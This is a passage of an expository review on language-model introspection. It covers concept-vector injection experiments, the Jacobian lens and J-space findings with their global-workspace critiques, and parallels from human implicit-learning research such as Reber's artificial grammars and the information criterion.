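Concept vectors can also be made from pictures. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that accept both text and images, using 150 nouns that are easy to picture. On each trial, the model had to report what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. The main test used a plain grey image as the background.

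Gemma-3-27B detected 44.7% of the vectors made from words. In 34.7% of trials it also named the concept without claiming to see it in the image. It gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. To check how often the vector alone would produce the right word, the researchers asked for the first word that came to mind during the same injection. Gemma gave the exact name in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. None of the other models showed this advantage. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61.3% of the injected concepts but gave the exact name in 3.3% of trials.

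The researchers also made a second vector for each concept by showing Gemma a picture of the object. They averaged its activations over the tokens that represent the image, then subtracted the average for all the pictures. When they injected this vector at layer 37 while the model answered, Gemma correctly reported the concept as a thought in 4.7% of trials, compared with 34.7% for the vector made from a word.

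The concept had the same name in both cases, so the way it was represented seems to have affected the report. This resembles a case in which a word for a state exists but the state does not lead the model to produce it. However, the researchers had chosen the layer and strength that worked best for vectors made from words. At layer 29, the success rates were similar, at 6.7% for pictures and 5.3% for words. Activations averaged over an image may also work poorly at positions where the model is writing text.

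When a picture-based vector was injected into the image tokens at layer 21, Gemma said that it saw the absent object in 47% to 49% of trials but reported an injected thought in no more than 2%. Stronger random vectors in the same place led it to report an injection in up to 46% of trials. If models simply noticed nameable content more readily, Gemma should have reported an injection more often for the picture-based vectors than for the random ones. It seems to have treated meaningful content as part of the picture and noise as an injection.

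Gemma could also name an injected concept without being asked about its thoughts. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked it to caption real photographs, injecting a concept into the image tokens made it mention an absent object in 87% of captions. The concept was easy to name, but the model described it as part of the photograph.

Gemma's success also depended on wording and context. It fell from 34.7% to 2.7% when an unrelated object was visible, and to zero when the question about the injection came before the question about what Gemma saw. Test conditions could therefore partly explain a difference of this size between two kinds of vector.

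### What happens without a word to start from

Almost every vector in these studies came from a word, and those made from pictures came from objects with familiar names. Random vectors are the simplest alternative. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 noticed them in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran 150 trials with random vectors injected at the answer, and Gemma-3-27B never reported one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found that models located random vectors less often than chance.

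These results don't establish that models overlook unlabelled states, because a random vector probably lacks more than a label. It may correspond to nothing that the model learned or uses, whereas an unnamed goal would affect how the model behaves. A model could therefore fail to notice random vectors but still notice an unnamed state that it uses often.

Lindsey also reversed concept vectors by multiplying them by −1. The reverse of "bread" has no obvious meaning, but at strength 4 Opus 4.1 detected such vectors about as often as ordinary ones. When asked what they were about, it gave words such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no clear pattern. Nobody knows what these vectors represent, so we can't be certain the answers were wrong. Lindsey suspects the model made them up but thinks the detection may be genuine.

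*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found something similar in Gemma. The researchers subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the difference in both its positive and negative directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of cases for pairs of easily detected concepts, compared with 3.2% for pairs of poorly detected ones. This fits with the gate features, which become less active when the researchers push a concept vector far in either direction.

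The researchers also removed the direction that separated detected from undetected concepts and looked for the main remaining differences among the detected concepts. Three of these differences triggered detection on their own, in both directions: casual versus formal language, concrete versus abstract ideas, and emotions versus careers. Each contrast can be described in a short phrase, but no single word names it. Gemma can therefore detect a vector that has no matching word.

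But these vectors are still made by reversing, subtracting or combining word vectors, so they cannot point outside the space that the word vectors span. Gemma's vectors at this layer have 5,376 dimensions, and 500 concept vectors can span at most 500 dimensions, or about 9% of the total. A state that the model uses could lie largely outside that space, where these experiments would not find it.

The choice of words narrows the sample further. Lederman and Mahowald used common English nouns for the 771 concepts they added to Lindsey's list. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in preliminary trials, because its purpose was to study successful reports. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would miss an ordinary concept, and even weaker evidence of how often it would miss one without a name.

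Lindsey's vector for capital letters is a partial exception, but it was one of a few hand-picked examples, and "all caps" is a familiar phrase.

A better test could start from the model's behaviour, as the search for AlphaZero's chess concepts did. Researchers would look for directions that change a language model's choices and check that neither people nor the model can readily describe them. They would then compare how often the model detects these directions with how often it detects word-based vectors of similar size and effect on behaviour. If it detected the unnamed directions less often, the lack of a label would be a more plausible explanation than it is for random vectors. Lindsey suggests testing representations of preferences and behavioural tendencies, which would come closer to this test, but many of those have names too.

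## The part of a representation that reaches speech

Only some of the information in a concept vector may lead a model to say the concept's name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, separates that part from the rest and tests each alone. In Claude models, a small part of each vector accounted for most of its effect on what the model reported. The models could also use a property of a text correctly when the property's name was not among the words they seemed ready to say.

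### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens ignores the layers between a middle-layer state and the output. The Jacobian lens estimates what those layers usually do to the state. Researchers build it in three steps:

1. They take the state at one layer and one position in a text, and consider a slight change to each of its numbers.
2. They calculate how much each change would alter the final-layer state, both at that position and at every later one. A table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
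3. They repeat this across 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each and average the tables.

In symbols:

*J*_ℓ = average over *t*, *t′* ≥ *t* and all passages of ∂*h*_final,*t′* / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the state at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *h*_final,*t′* is the final-layer state at the same position or a later one. The fraction gives the change in the final state for a small change in the earlier one. To read a state, researchers multiply it by *J*_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last steps:

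token scores = *W*_U · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ)

*W*_U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's standard rescaling. If *J*_ℓ left every state unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging separates words a state could lead to from words the model is about to output. Suppose a direction represents spiders and raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of three texts. It also raises "eight" by 3 in a text with a question about how many legs the animal has, and "no" by 3 in a text with a question about whether the animal is an insect. In the third text, which is about webs, it raises neither "eight" nor "no". The average effects are then 2 for "spider", 1 for "eight" and 1 for "no". Over 1,000 texts, the average effects that depend on one question shrink towards zero, while the effect on "spider" remains.

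In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, although the model never wrote it. In the last few layers, the lens ranked the rest of "crookedly" first instead.

The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore focus on the layers between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. They do not know whether the earlier layers contain nothing the model could report or whether the lens fails to read them.

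### Splitting a concept in two

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called a lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough lens vectors could reproduce any state. The J-space contains only the states that a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can reproduce when added in positive amounts. The limit of 25 is somewhat arbitrary, but it is about the number that the researchers typically found active at once.

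To split a concept vector, they looked for the combination of 16 lens vectors that came closest to it:

concept vector = J-space component + remainder

The concept vectors were made with Lindsey's "Tell me about" prompts. The J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of a vector's variance (here, its squared length), so it was typically about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

The researchers then tested which part affects what the model says. They told the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they exchanged its chosen item for another:

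new state = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

*V* holds the vectors for the two items, *c* gives the amount of each in the state *h*, and σ exchanges the two amounts. If a state contains 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby", the swap leaves it with 1 unit of "soccer" and 5 of "rugby", and everything else stays the same. After this swap, a model that had been about to answer "Soccer" answered "Rugby". The item swapped in was never among the model's ten most likely answers beforehand.

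| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders | 5% |

The remainder's small effect might have been indirect, because later layers could use it to rebuild the concept inside the J-space. To check, the researchers repeated the swap while holding the relevant lens coordinates (how much of each lens vector the state contains) at their original values at every position and layer. The remainder then had no effect.

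Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of the injected-thought test. When they started Claude's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, its most likely guess was "elephant", much as Qwen's usual wrong guess was "apple". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question. They suspected that the model was drawing its answer from the J-space at those earlier positions, so they injected lens vectors there, and the model named the injected concept in most trials. When they injected "lightning", for example, the model said "lightning" when it came to name the thought, but not earlier in its answer.

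The J-space component of a concept vector worked almost as well as a pure lens vector at getting the model to name the concept. The remainder rarely had this effect, even at several times the strength, and almost never did when the researchers held the lens coordinates fixed. When they switched off the 1% of attention heads that most strongly and faithfully copied lens vectors between positions, the model's rate of reporting the injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate.

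Scoring depended on whether the model produced the concept's word, so this test measures identification, not detection. Gemma could often detect an injection without naming the concept, so a remainder might still lead a model to say "yes, something is there". Injecting remainders alone and scoring only the yes-or-no answer would test this.

### Properties that a model uses without naming them

The swap and injection tests concern concepts that researchers put into the model. To study properties that the model infers on its own, Gurnee and colleagues gave it the same passage after two different questions. The first question asked it to predict the next word, which required using a property of the text, and the second asked it to name that property.

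In one passage, the grammar called for an adjective. When the model was asked for the next word, it correctly gave an adjective, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the lens's top ten words at any point in the passage. When the model was asked what part of speech would come next, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions, and it answered "adjective".

Verb tense worked the same way. The model continued a passage correctly in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens until the researchers asked when the events took place. They found the same pattern for British or American spelling, formality, singular or plural, and tone. In each case the model must have represented the property even when its name didn't appear in the lens, because the model's predictions were consistent with that property.

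A word missing from the top ten could still be present more weakly. A separate experiment addresses this with linear probes that read a property after the researchers had removed its J-space component. It covered four kinds of property, including tense and programming language, with 24 examples of each. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Telling the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense raised "past" sharply in the ranking but hardly moved the probe. A property and its name can therefore vary separately inside the model.

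These properties all have ordinary names, so a lack of vocabulary cannot explain why the names were absent. The phrase "part of speech" also indicated what kind of label the model should produce. Nobody could ask such a direct question about a state with no known category.

Further tests show when the name affects the model's behaviour. In eight passages, the researchers swapped the lens vector for the passage's language with another language's, such as Spanish with French. In eleven others, they swapped line lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties.

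| Task | Name or number in the lens | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a Spanish passage | Yes | None: the model keeps writing Spanish |
| Name the passage's language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | "García Márquez" becomes "Hugo" |
| Break a line at the right length | No | None |
| State the length of the line | Yes | "46" becomes "65" |
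| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | "F" becomes "S" |

A model's running count of characters can guide its line breaks without appearing as a number, but the model can turn it into a number when asked. The swap could make the model's report false without harming its performance. For example, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, but continued it in fluent Spanish.

The name "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often when the model was only continuing the text as when it had to name the language. Finding a word in the lens therefore does not show that the model is using it for the current task.

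### What a model can do with the J-space suppressed

To see what depends on the J-space more generally, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for any words among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not just stop the model from saying its answer. They then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

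Even with the widest band, it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, finding an answer in a passage and deciding whether a sentence was grammatical. On translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and two-step reasoning questions, it did much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose J-space the researchers had left intact. Its accuracy on one set of two-step questions dropped to nearly zero. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

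According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space, but the results only partly support this. Performance held up on multiple-choice knowledge questions but fell sharply on other tasks, including TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer to a factual question itself. The drop on TriviaQA may come from having to produce the answer, not from having to remember it.

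Suppressing the J-space also changed how models described themselves. Asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally used the language of feeling and experience. Removing the ten most active lens vectors from the first third of the band left its writing fluent but more mechanical. Its description of a person waiting by the phone for bad news changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support descriptions of experience in general, and this result does not show that the model's descriptions of itself were true.

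### What follows from the definition

Gurnee and colleagues chose lens vectors because the vectors make words more likely, so we should expect swapping them to change which word a model says. Some of the other results are also less informative than they first appear.

The remainder is what is left after the researchers fit 16 lens vectors as closely as they can, so it is at right angles to them. If the lens vector for "rugby" is one of the 16, the remainder's average direct effect on the score of "rugby" is zero by definition. This makes a low figure likely, but the 5% result was not quite guaranteed. An average of zero still allows strong effects in particular texts, and later layers could have rebuilt the word from the other 93% of the vector.

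The researchers also rescaled both parts to the same size. The J-space component is naturally much shorter, so this enlarged it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison therefore shows which part is more effective for its size, not how much each contributes in normal use. The rescaling matters less in the injection test, since even much stronger remainders had little effect.

In the swap test, holding the lens coordinates fixed is even weaker evidence. In the last layers, lens vectors are nearly the same as the rows of the unembedding matrix that give each word its score, so fixing the "rugby" coordinate there almost fixes the score of "rugby" itself. The remainder would then have little effect on the answer, whatever it had done in the earlier layers.

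Stronger evidence comes from tasks in which the answer differs from the swapped word. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider without saying so. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the answer that was correct for the new word in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken word took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the number, and that the swap didn't work merely because the vector for "spider" contained a little of "eight".

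In a further test, the researchers built a vector for each unspoken step without the lens, by averaging the model's activations over prompts that implied the same thing through different clues. They then split each vector as before.

| Part swapped, in 90 two-step questions | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-space component (10–15% of the variance) | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the unspoken step's lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

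Here the researchers fixed the coordinates for the unspoken step, such as "China", and left the coordinates for the answer free to change, so the test's design did not guarantee the fall from 28% to 6%. The fall is good evidence that the model's reasoning about these concepts passes largely through directions also tied to their names.

One vector can also serve several purposes, which the definition does not guarantee. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 such swaps produced the correct answer for the substituted item, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, the swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may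 represent them in directions that do not match the lens vectors for their names.

Like the earlier injection studies, these tests used only concepts with names. They show that the part of a named concept's representation that is closest to words matters most for reporting the concept, but they don't show what happens when a representation has no such part.

### The comparison with a global workspace

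Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, specialised brain processes work largely in parallel and outside awareness, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available for speech, reasoning and planning. Gurnee and colleagues' claim is about this availability, and they take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

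Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They also objected that an early draft had not shown two features they expect of a workspace: sudden, all-or-nothing entry and competition for limited room. Gurnee and colleagues responded with new experiments.

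One experiment blended the input vectors of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the state usually settled close to one country or the other. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence while thinking about a concept and solving an arithmetic problem. The answer reached the lens's top five in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the model only had to solve the problem. Dehaene and Naccache take these results as signs of a limited capacity, though perhaps not with the same limits as in people.

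They also suggested a test in which someone must avoid an obvious answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the implied country or a different country. Removing the lens vector for "France" from the early part of the band made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it, but hardly changed its ability to name France on request. Some other information must therefore have carried the concept through those layers, so a correct report does not need the concept's lens vector at every stage.

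Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, in the same collection, distinguish three increasingly strong claims: that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning, that these form a single connected stream, and that the stream links specialised modules as the theory describes. They find strong support for the first claim but only suggestive evidence for the second, and the paper itself reports no evidence of clearly separate modules. The first claim alone raises the possibility that a model's other representations go unreported.

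Feed-forward blocks amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions from one layer to the next, and the paper treats this as a sign that many parts of the model use them. Butlin and colleagues' most relevant objection is that the lens would tend to select directions with large effects anyway. A fairer comparison would use directions that affect the final state just as strongly but match no word. If the model amplified those equally, wide influence would not be unique to nameable content.

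Other critics question the interpretation more than the measurements. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the J-space captures something significant, whether or not it resembles a workspace, but warns against reading too much into analysis done after the fact. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". This is a serious objection to any attempt to measure experience by looking for states a model can put into words. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim about reports, because the swap and injection tests could have contradicted that claim.

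### Tests on open models

Most of the experiments used Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public, but Gurnee and colleagues released their code so others could apply the lens to other models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for the invited commentary.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) applied the lens to Minerva-7B, an open model trained mainly on Italian and English. They gave it 25 facts, each with a falsehood presented in five ways. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt took it for granted and asked about something else, but for only one to four when the prompt stated it and then asked for the truth. As with the part-of-speech examples, the model's answer depended heavily on whether the question asked for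 the relevant information.

In 25 cases, the model repeated a falsehood although the lens still showed the true answer. Removing the false word's lens vector restored the correct answer in 11 of them. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's vector or the true word's vector restored it in none. Removing a word's lens vector makes that word less likely almost by definition, but this did not guarantee that the correct answer would replace it.

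Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe that distinguished true from false statements with 77% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction restored no correct answers. This supports the distinction between information a model represents and information it can report, although they did not repeat the tests in which researchers split concept vectors or asked models about injected thoughts.

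### Concepts longer than one token

The lens has one vector for each token, so it can show a longer word only in pieces, such as "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis". A concept that needs a phrase may be spread over many tokens or may not be recognisable.

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a model's activations into many features, to examine what lies outside the J-space. Excluding features that simply produce the next token, at most about 15% of the features at any layer pointed clearly towards a few lens vectors. Features outside the J-space included one for the variable in a loop that counts down and another for the first digit of a page range in a citation. They describe such features as having no nameable concept, but people can describe both in a short phrase, so the features resemble states that lack a single word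 rather than states that can't be described.

One proposed extension, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, Claude writes short passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers average the model's states at the end of those passages and calculate:

template = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average state before word *w*, and μ is the average across all words. Σ describes how the numbers in the states vary together, and λ*I* is a small adjustment that keeps the calculation stable. The resulting direction distinguishes states in which the model is about to say *w* from other states.

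On two-step questions, the original lens did much worse as the unspoken word grew from one token to four, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, but swapping the lens vectors for the first token of each name did not. The template lens sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the final answer too early, because its templates come from moments just before a word appears.

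The template lens also requires researchers to choose its words in advance. Another method, the oracle lens, trains one model to turn phrases into template-like vectors and another to propose phrases whose combined vectors approximate a given state. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read a faulty piece of code, the method produced "delete keys while iterating", which described the error. On average, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the model's states, after adjusting for how the numbers in those states vary together. The remaining variance may include both content that other phrases would capture and content that can't be captured by any phrase.

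Gurnee and colleagues give two possible reasons why the reportable states they found are so closely tied to words. Their methods may miss other kinds of reportable states, or models may favour states tied to words because producing words is the only way they can act. They predict that, if the second explanation is right, models that can also generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace.

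## Implicit learning, and whether people were asked about the right knowledge

A language model can continue a passage in the past tense even when "past" is not among the words it seems ready to say. Similarly, people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of their language. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber reproduced this effect in the laboratory and named it implicit learning. Critics later objected that people had learned something simpler than the rules Reber asked about, and could have reported it. Researchers who question a model about its internal state can also ask about the wrong thing.

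### Sorting letter strings without stating the rules

Reber produced strings of letters with a finite-state grammar, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a letter, and any route from the start to the exit spells a grammatical string. Here is a grammar simpler than Reber's:

| Point | Letters available |
|---|---|
| 1 (start) | M leads to point 2; V leads to point 3 |
| 2 | T leads back to point 2; V leads to point 4 |
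| 3 | X leads back to point 3; T leads to point 4 |
| 4 | R ends the string |

One route produces the string MTTVR, and another produces VXTR. A string that starts with M continues with any number of Ts and ends in VR. A string that starts with V continues with any number of Xs and ends in TR.

People in this kind of experiment memorise grammatical strings of letters before they know that any rules exist. Reber found that the more strings people had studied, the more easily they memorised new grammatical ones. They were then told that rules governed the order of the letters, but not what the rules were, and were asked to sort new strings as grammatical or ungrammatical. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) reports that they sorted 79% of 44 strings correctly, while *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) gives the figure as 69%. Guessing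 would have produced about 50%, so on either figure they had learned something, though they could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously learned the rules themselves.

Nissen and Bullemer (1987) looked for a similar effect in people's reaction times. In their serial reaction time task, a signal appears in one of four locations, and the person presses the matching button as fast as possible. The locations follow a repeating sequence that the experimenter does not mention. Willingham and colleagues (1989) used the ten-step sequence DBCACBDCBA for 400 trials. People who saw this sequence sped up more than a group who saw the locations in random order, even those who said afterwards that they had noticed no sequence.

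Berry and Broadbent (1984) asked people to manage a simulated sugar factory. On each trial, the person chose how many workers to employ and then saw how much sugar the factory produced. The aim was to reach and maintain a target output. Output depended on the previous output as well as the new number of workers, so the same choice could give different results. A second version used the same equation but replaced the factory with a computer "person" whom the participant had to keep friendly.

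With practice, people hit the target more often in a second block of 30 trials than in the first, but did no better on a questionnaire about the system. Some protested that they were "unable to put it into words". Explaining the system to people improved their answers to the questionnaire but not their control of it.

### The information criterion

Shanks and St. John argue that such results do not show unconscious learning unless they meet the information criterion, which requires researchers to establish that the awareness test covers the same information that improved people's performance. Suppose a researcher designs a task around information *I*, but people improve by learning something else, *I\**. If the researcher asks only about *I*, people will fail the test even if they are fully aware of *I\**. A separate requirement, the sensitivity criterion, is that the test can detect all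 of people's relevant conscious knowledge.

In the 1950s, researchers asked people to say whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter said "umhmm" after every plural noun. People began to produce more plural nouns but could not report the connection. Dulany (1961) showed that they had been testing a different idea, that the experimenter approved when they kept naming things in the same category. Someone who had just won approval for "emeralds" would go on to "rubies", which is also plural. Their idea was wrong, but following it produced much the same behaviour as the right one. Psychologists call such an idea a correlated hypothesis. These people knew what was guiding their choices, but an experimenter who listened only for "plural nouns" would have missed it.

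People can also improve at a task by learning only part of a pattern. Lewicki and colleagues (1987) showed people a target in one of four quadrants of a screen, in sets of seven trials. The target's location on the seventh trial depended on where it had appeared on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6. Across 4,608 sets, people became faster at finding the target, but none could describe the rules. The researchers counted a person as aware only if they could give a complete combination of four locations and the seventh location that followed. But the sixth location alone helped predict the seventh. If the target was in quadrant A on the sixth trial, it was twice as likely to appear next in A or D as in B or C. Someone who had noticed only this could have responded faster and still failed the awareness test.

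### Letter pairs without rules

The small grammar shows how far a person can get with partial knowledge. Suppose someone memorises MTVR, MTTVR, VXTR and VXXTR. These strings contain only eight of the 25 possible pairs of the five letters: MT, TT, TV, VR, VX, XX, XT and TR. The person now accepts a new string if all its pairs look familiar and rejects it otherwise:

| New string | Grammatical? | Unfamiliar pairs | Decision | Correct? |
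|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTTTVR | Yes | None | Accept | Yes |
| MTTTTVR | Yes | None | Accept | Yes |
| VXXXTR | Yes | None | Accept | Yes |
| MVR | Yes | MV | Reject | No |
| MXTR | No | MX | Reject | Yes |
| VRXT | No | RX | Reject | Yes |
| TMVR | No | TM, MV | Reject | Yes |
| MTTR | No | None | Accept | No |

The person sorts six of the eight strings correctly, or 75%, without knowing that the first letter of a string limits how it can end. If the experimenter asks for the rules, the person cannot state any correctly, but could easily say that MT looks more familiar than MX.

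People in these experiments do mention letter pairs. When Reber and Allen (1978) asked participants to justify their decisions, participants gave reasons for 821 of 2,000, most often that a pair of letters was or was not allowed. The first pair in the string accounted for 30% of the reasons. Perruchet (2008), in *Implicit Learning*, notes that Reber and Allen recognised this knowledge but still attributed the sorting to unconscious rules.

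Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) tested whether such knowledge was enough to explain people's scores. For each string, people marked the part that made it grammatical or the part that broke the rules. The researchers then calculated how reliable each marked feature was:

validity of a feature = share of the test strings containing it that belong to the category for which the person marked it

In the table above, for instance, three strings contain TT and two of them are grammatical, so TT has a validity of 2/3 as a reason to accept a string. If people sort by the features they mark, someone whose features have an average validity of 0.65 should sort about 65% of the strings correctly. When Dulany and colleagues plotted people's scores against the average validity of the features they had marked, the slope did not differ significantly from 1 or the intercept from 0, as predicted. These features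 therefore accounted for the sorting without any further knowledge of rules, but only when the researchers took each feature's position in the string into account.

In training, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) showed one group whole grammatical strings and another group only the letter pairs from those strings. The second group could not have learned rules about whole strings, but its sorting scores did not differ significantly from the first group's.

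They also asked people trained on whole strings to rate how familiar pairs seemed. People rated only three of the 25 pairs they had seen as less familiar than any new pair, and their ratings correlated at 0.61 with how often each pair had appeared. In another test, the ungrammatical strings contained either forbidden pairs or permitted pairs in a forbidden order. On a scale where zero meant random guessing, people scored 22 at spotting the first kind but only 7 at spotting the second. The person in the worked example makes the same kind of mistake by accepting MTTR.

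Knowledge of letter pairs does not explain everything, because people can still sort strings above chance when every letter changes, with C always replacing M, for example. In one experiment, studying letter strings helped people sort sequences of musical tones with the same structure, although it raised correct answers by only about 5%. According to Dienes and Berry, people who had trained on whole strings could transfer their knowledge to a new kind of material, unlike people who had trained only on pairs. Shanks and St. John suggest that people may have learned simple facts that do not depend on particular letters, such as that the first two symbols are never the same. They think people might be able to report such facts if asked.

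Chan (1992) replaced the letters with symbols that people found very hard to put into words, which makes the experiment especially relevant to states without verbal labels. When asked about pairs and possible continuations, people showed knowledge only of the beginnings and ends of the sequences, but their sorting also depended on symbols in the middle. The questions may have missed this knowledge because people had no words for it, or because they had learned a property of the whole sequence, such as its symmetry, which a question about pairs would not detect.

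### The same problem in the other tasks

Willingham and colleagues used a repeating ten-step sequence in which locations B and C each appeared three times and A and D twice. People could respond faster just by expecting B and C. Shanks and colleagues (1994) therefore gave a comparison group an irregular series with the same frequencies. People who saw the repeating sequence but reported no knowledge of it did not speed up significantly more than this group. They may have learned only which locations were common, which nobody had asked them about.

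Reed and Johnson (1994) designed a sequence that ruled out this explanation. They trained people on 121342314324, where each digit stands for a location, and then switched to 123413214243. Both sequences use every location three times and, when repeated, every possible move between two different locations once, so knowing which locations or moves were common could not help. People slowed down after the switch, so they had learned something about longer runs, such as that 1 followed 1–2 in the first sequence. But when shown runs of three locations, they recognised the ones from training no better than chance. This is much better evidence of learning without awareness, because the recognition test covered the runs that people had learned. The remaining dispute is whether that test was sensitive enough.

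Shanks and St. John suggest that people controlling the sugar factory learn what to do in particular situations, not how the system works. Someone might remember that a certain number of workers helped when output was low, which would improve their control without helping them describe the equation. Berry replies that the questionnaire did not ask for general rules. It gave people a recent history of the system and asked what output would follow, or how many workers they would need to reach the target. These questions are close to the decisions people make when they control the factory, so the information criterion is a weaker objection here than Shanks and St. John suppose.

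Stanley and colleagues (1989) let people choose what to report. After every ten trials, learners wrote instructions for someone else, and the researchers gave these to new participants. A learner's performance could improve suddenly, but their instructions did not help others until about four blocks later. Learners were free to include examples and rules of thumb, so it is hard to attribute the delay to researchers asking about the wrong knowledge.

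### What the critics of the criterion replied

The replies published with Shanks and St. John's article mostly accepted that experimenters must identify what people have learned, but disagreed about what follows once that is known. Reber and Winter reject the choice between rules and fragments. They argue that people build an abstract representation out of two- and three-letter fragments, and that only such a representation can explain why they succeed with new letters or tones. On this view, people who reported the fragments would still leave some of their knowledge unreported.

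Reber and Winter also argue that close questioning changes what people know, because a person who answers enough questions may work out something they had not consciously noticed while sorting. Perruchet and Gallego agree that the knowledge consists of fragments, but they note that even if people can bring the fragments to mind when asked, this does not show that they do so when they judge a string. The assumption that a matching report reveals the basis of a decision would need its own evidence.

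Cleeremans gives a reason to doubt that conscious memories of fragments fully explain people's performance. In reaction-time experiments, a complicated grammar allowed thousands of possible runs of up to six locations, and people's speed reflected how likely each location was given the preceding ones. Cleeremans finds it implausible that people who were simply responding to each signal had consciously memorised all these runs. Even if they could recall some of them, that would not show that those memories produced the fast responses.

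Berry objects to how Shanks and St. John treat untested knowledge. Shanks and St. John say that people could perhaps have reported simple regularities "if asked", but in many of the experiments nobody asked them. If an experiment fails the information criterion, it has not established that the knowledge was unconscious, but the failure does not show that the knowledge was conscious.

Dienes and Perner identify a more basic difficulty. If people have unconscious knowledge of letter pairs, a test that shows them exactly those pairs in a similar setting should draw on that knowledge too. Matching the test more closely to what people have learned, as the information criterion requires, therefore makes a failure more informative but makes a correct answer weaker evidence of conscious knowledge.

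Dienes and Berry later accepted that, for grammars built from letters, there was no convincing evidence of knowledge that a well-matched choice test could not elicit. But free descriptions were still less accurate than people's own decisions in an experiment by Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991). People made 100 sorting decisions and then described the rules or strategies they had used. The researchers applied these descriptions to the same task and got 53% correct, compared with 63% for the people themselves. People could have mentioned letter pairs when asked for strategies, so a misplaced question about rules cannot easily explain the whole gap. Dienes and Berry prefer to test whether people know that they know, using their confidence in each answer.

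### Whether a model shares the researcher's concept

Researchers usually name a concept vector after the word or contrast they used to make it. In the model, the vector may represent something else that tends to occur with that word or contrast. A report that doesn't match the researchers' name for the vector could therefore correctly describe what it represents in the model.

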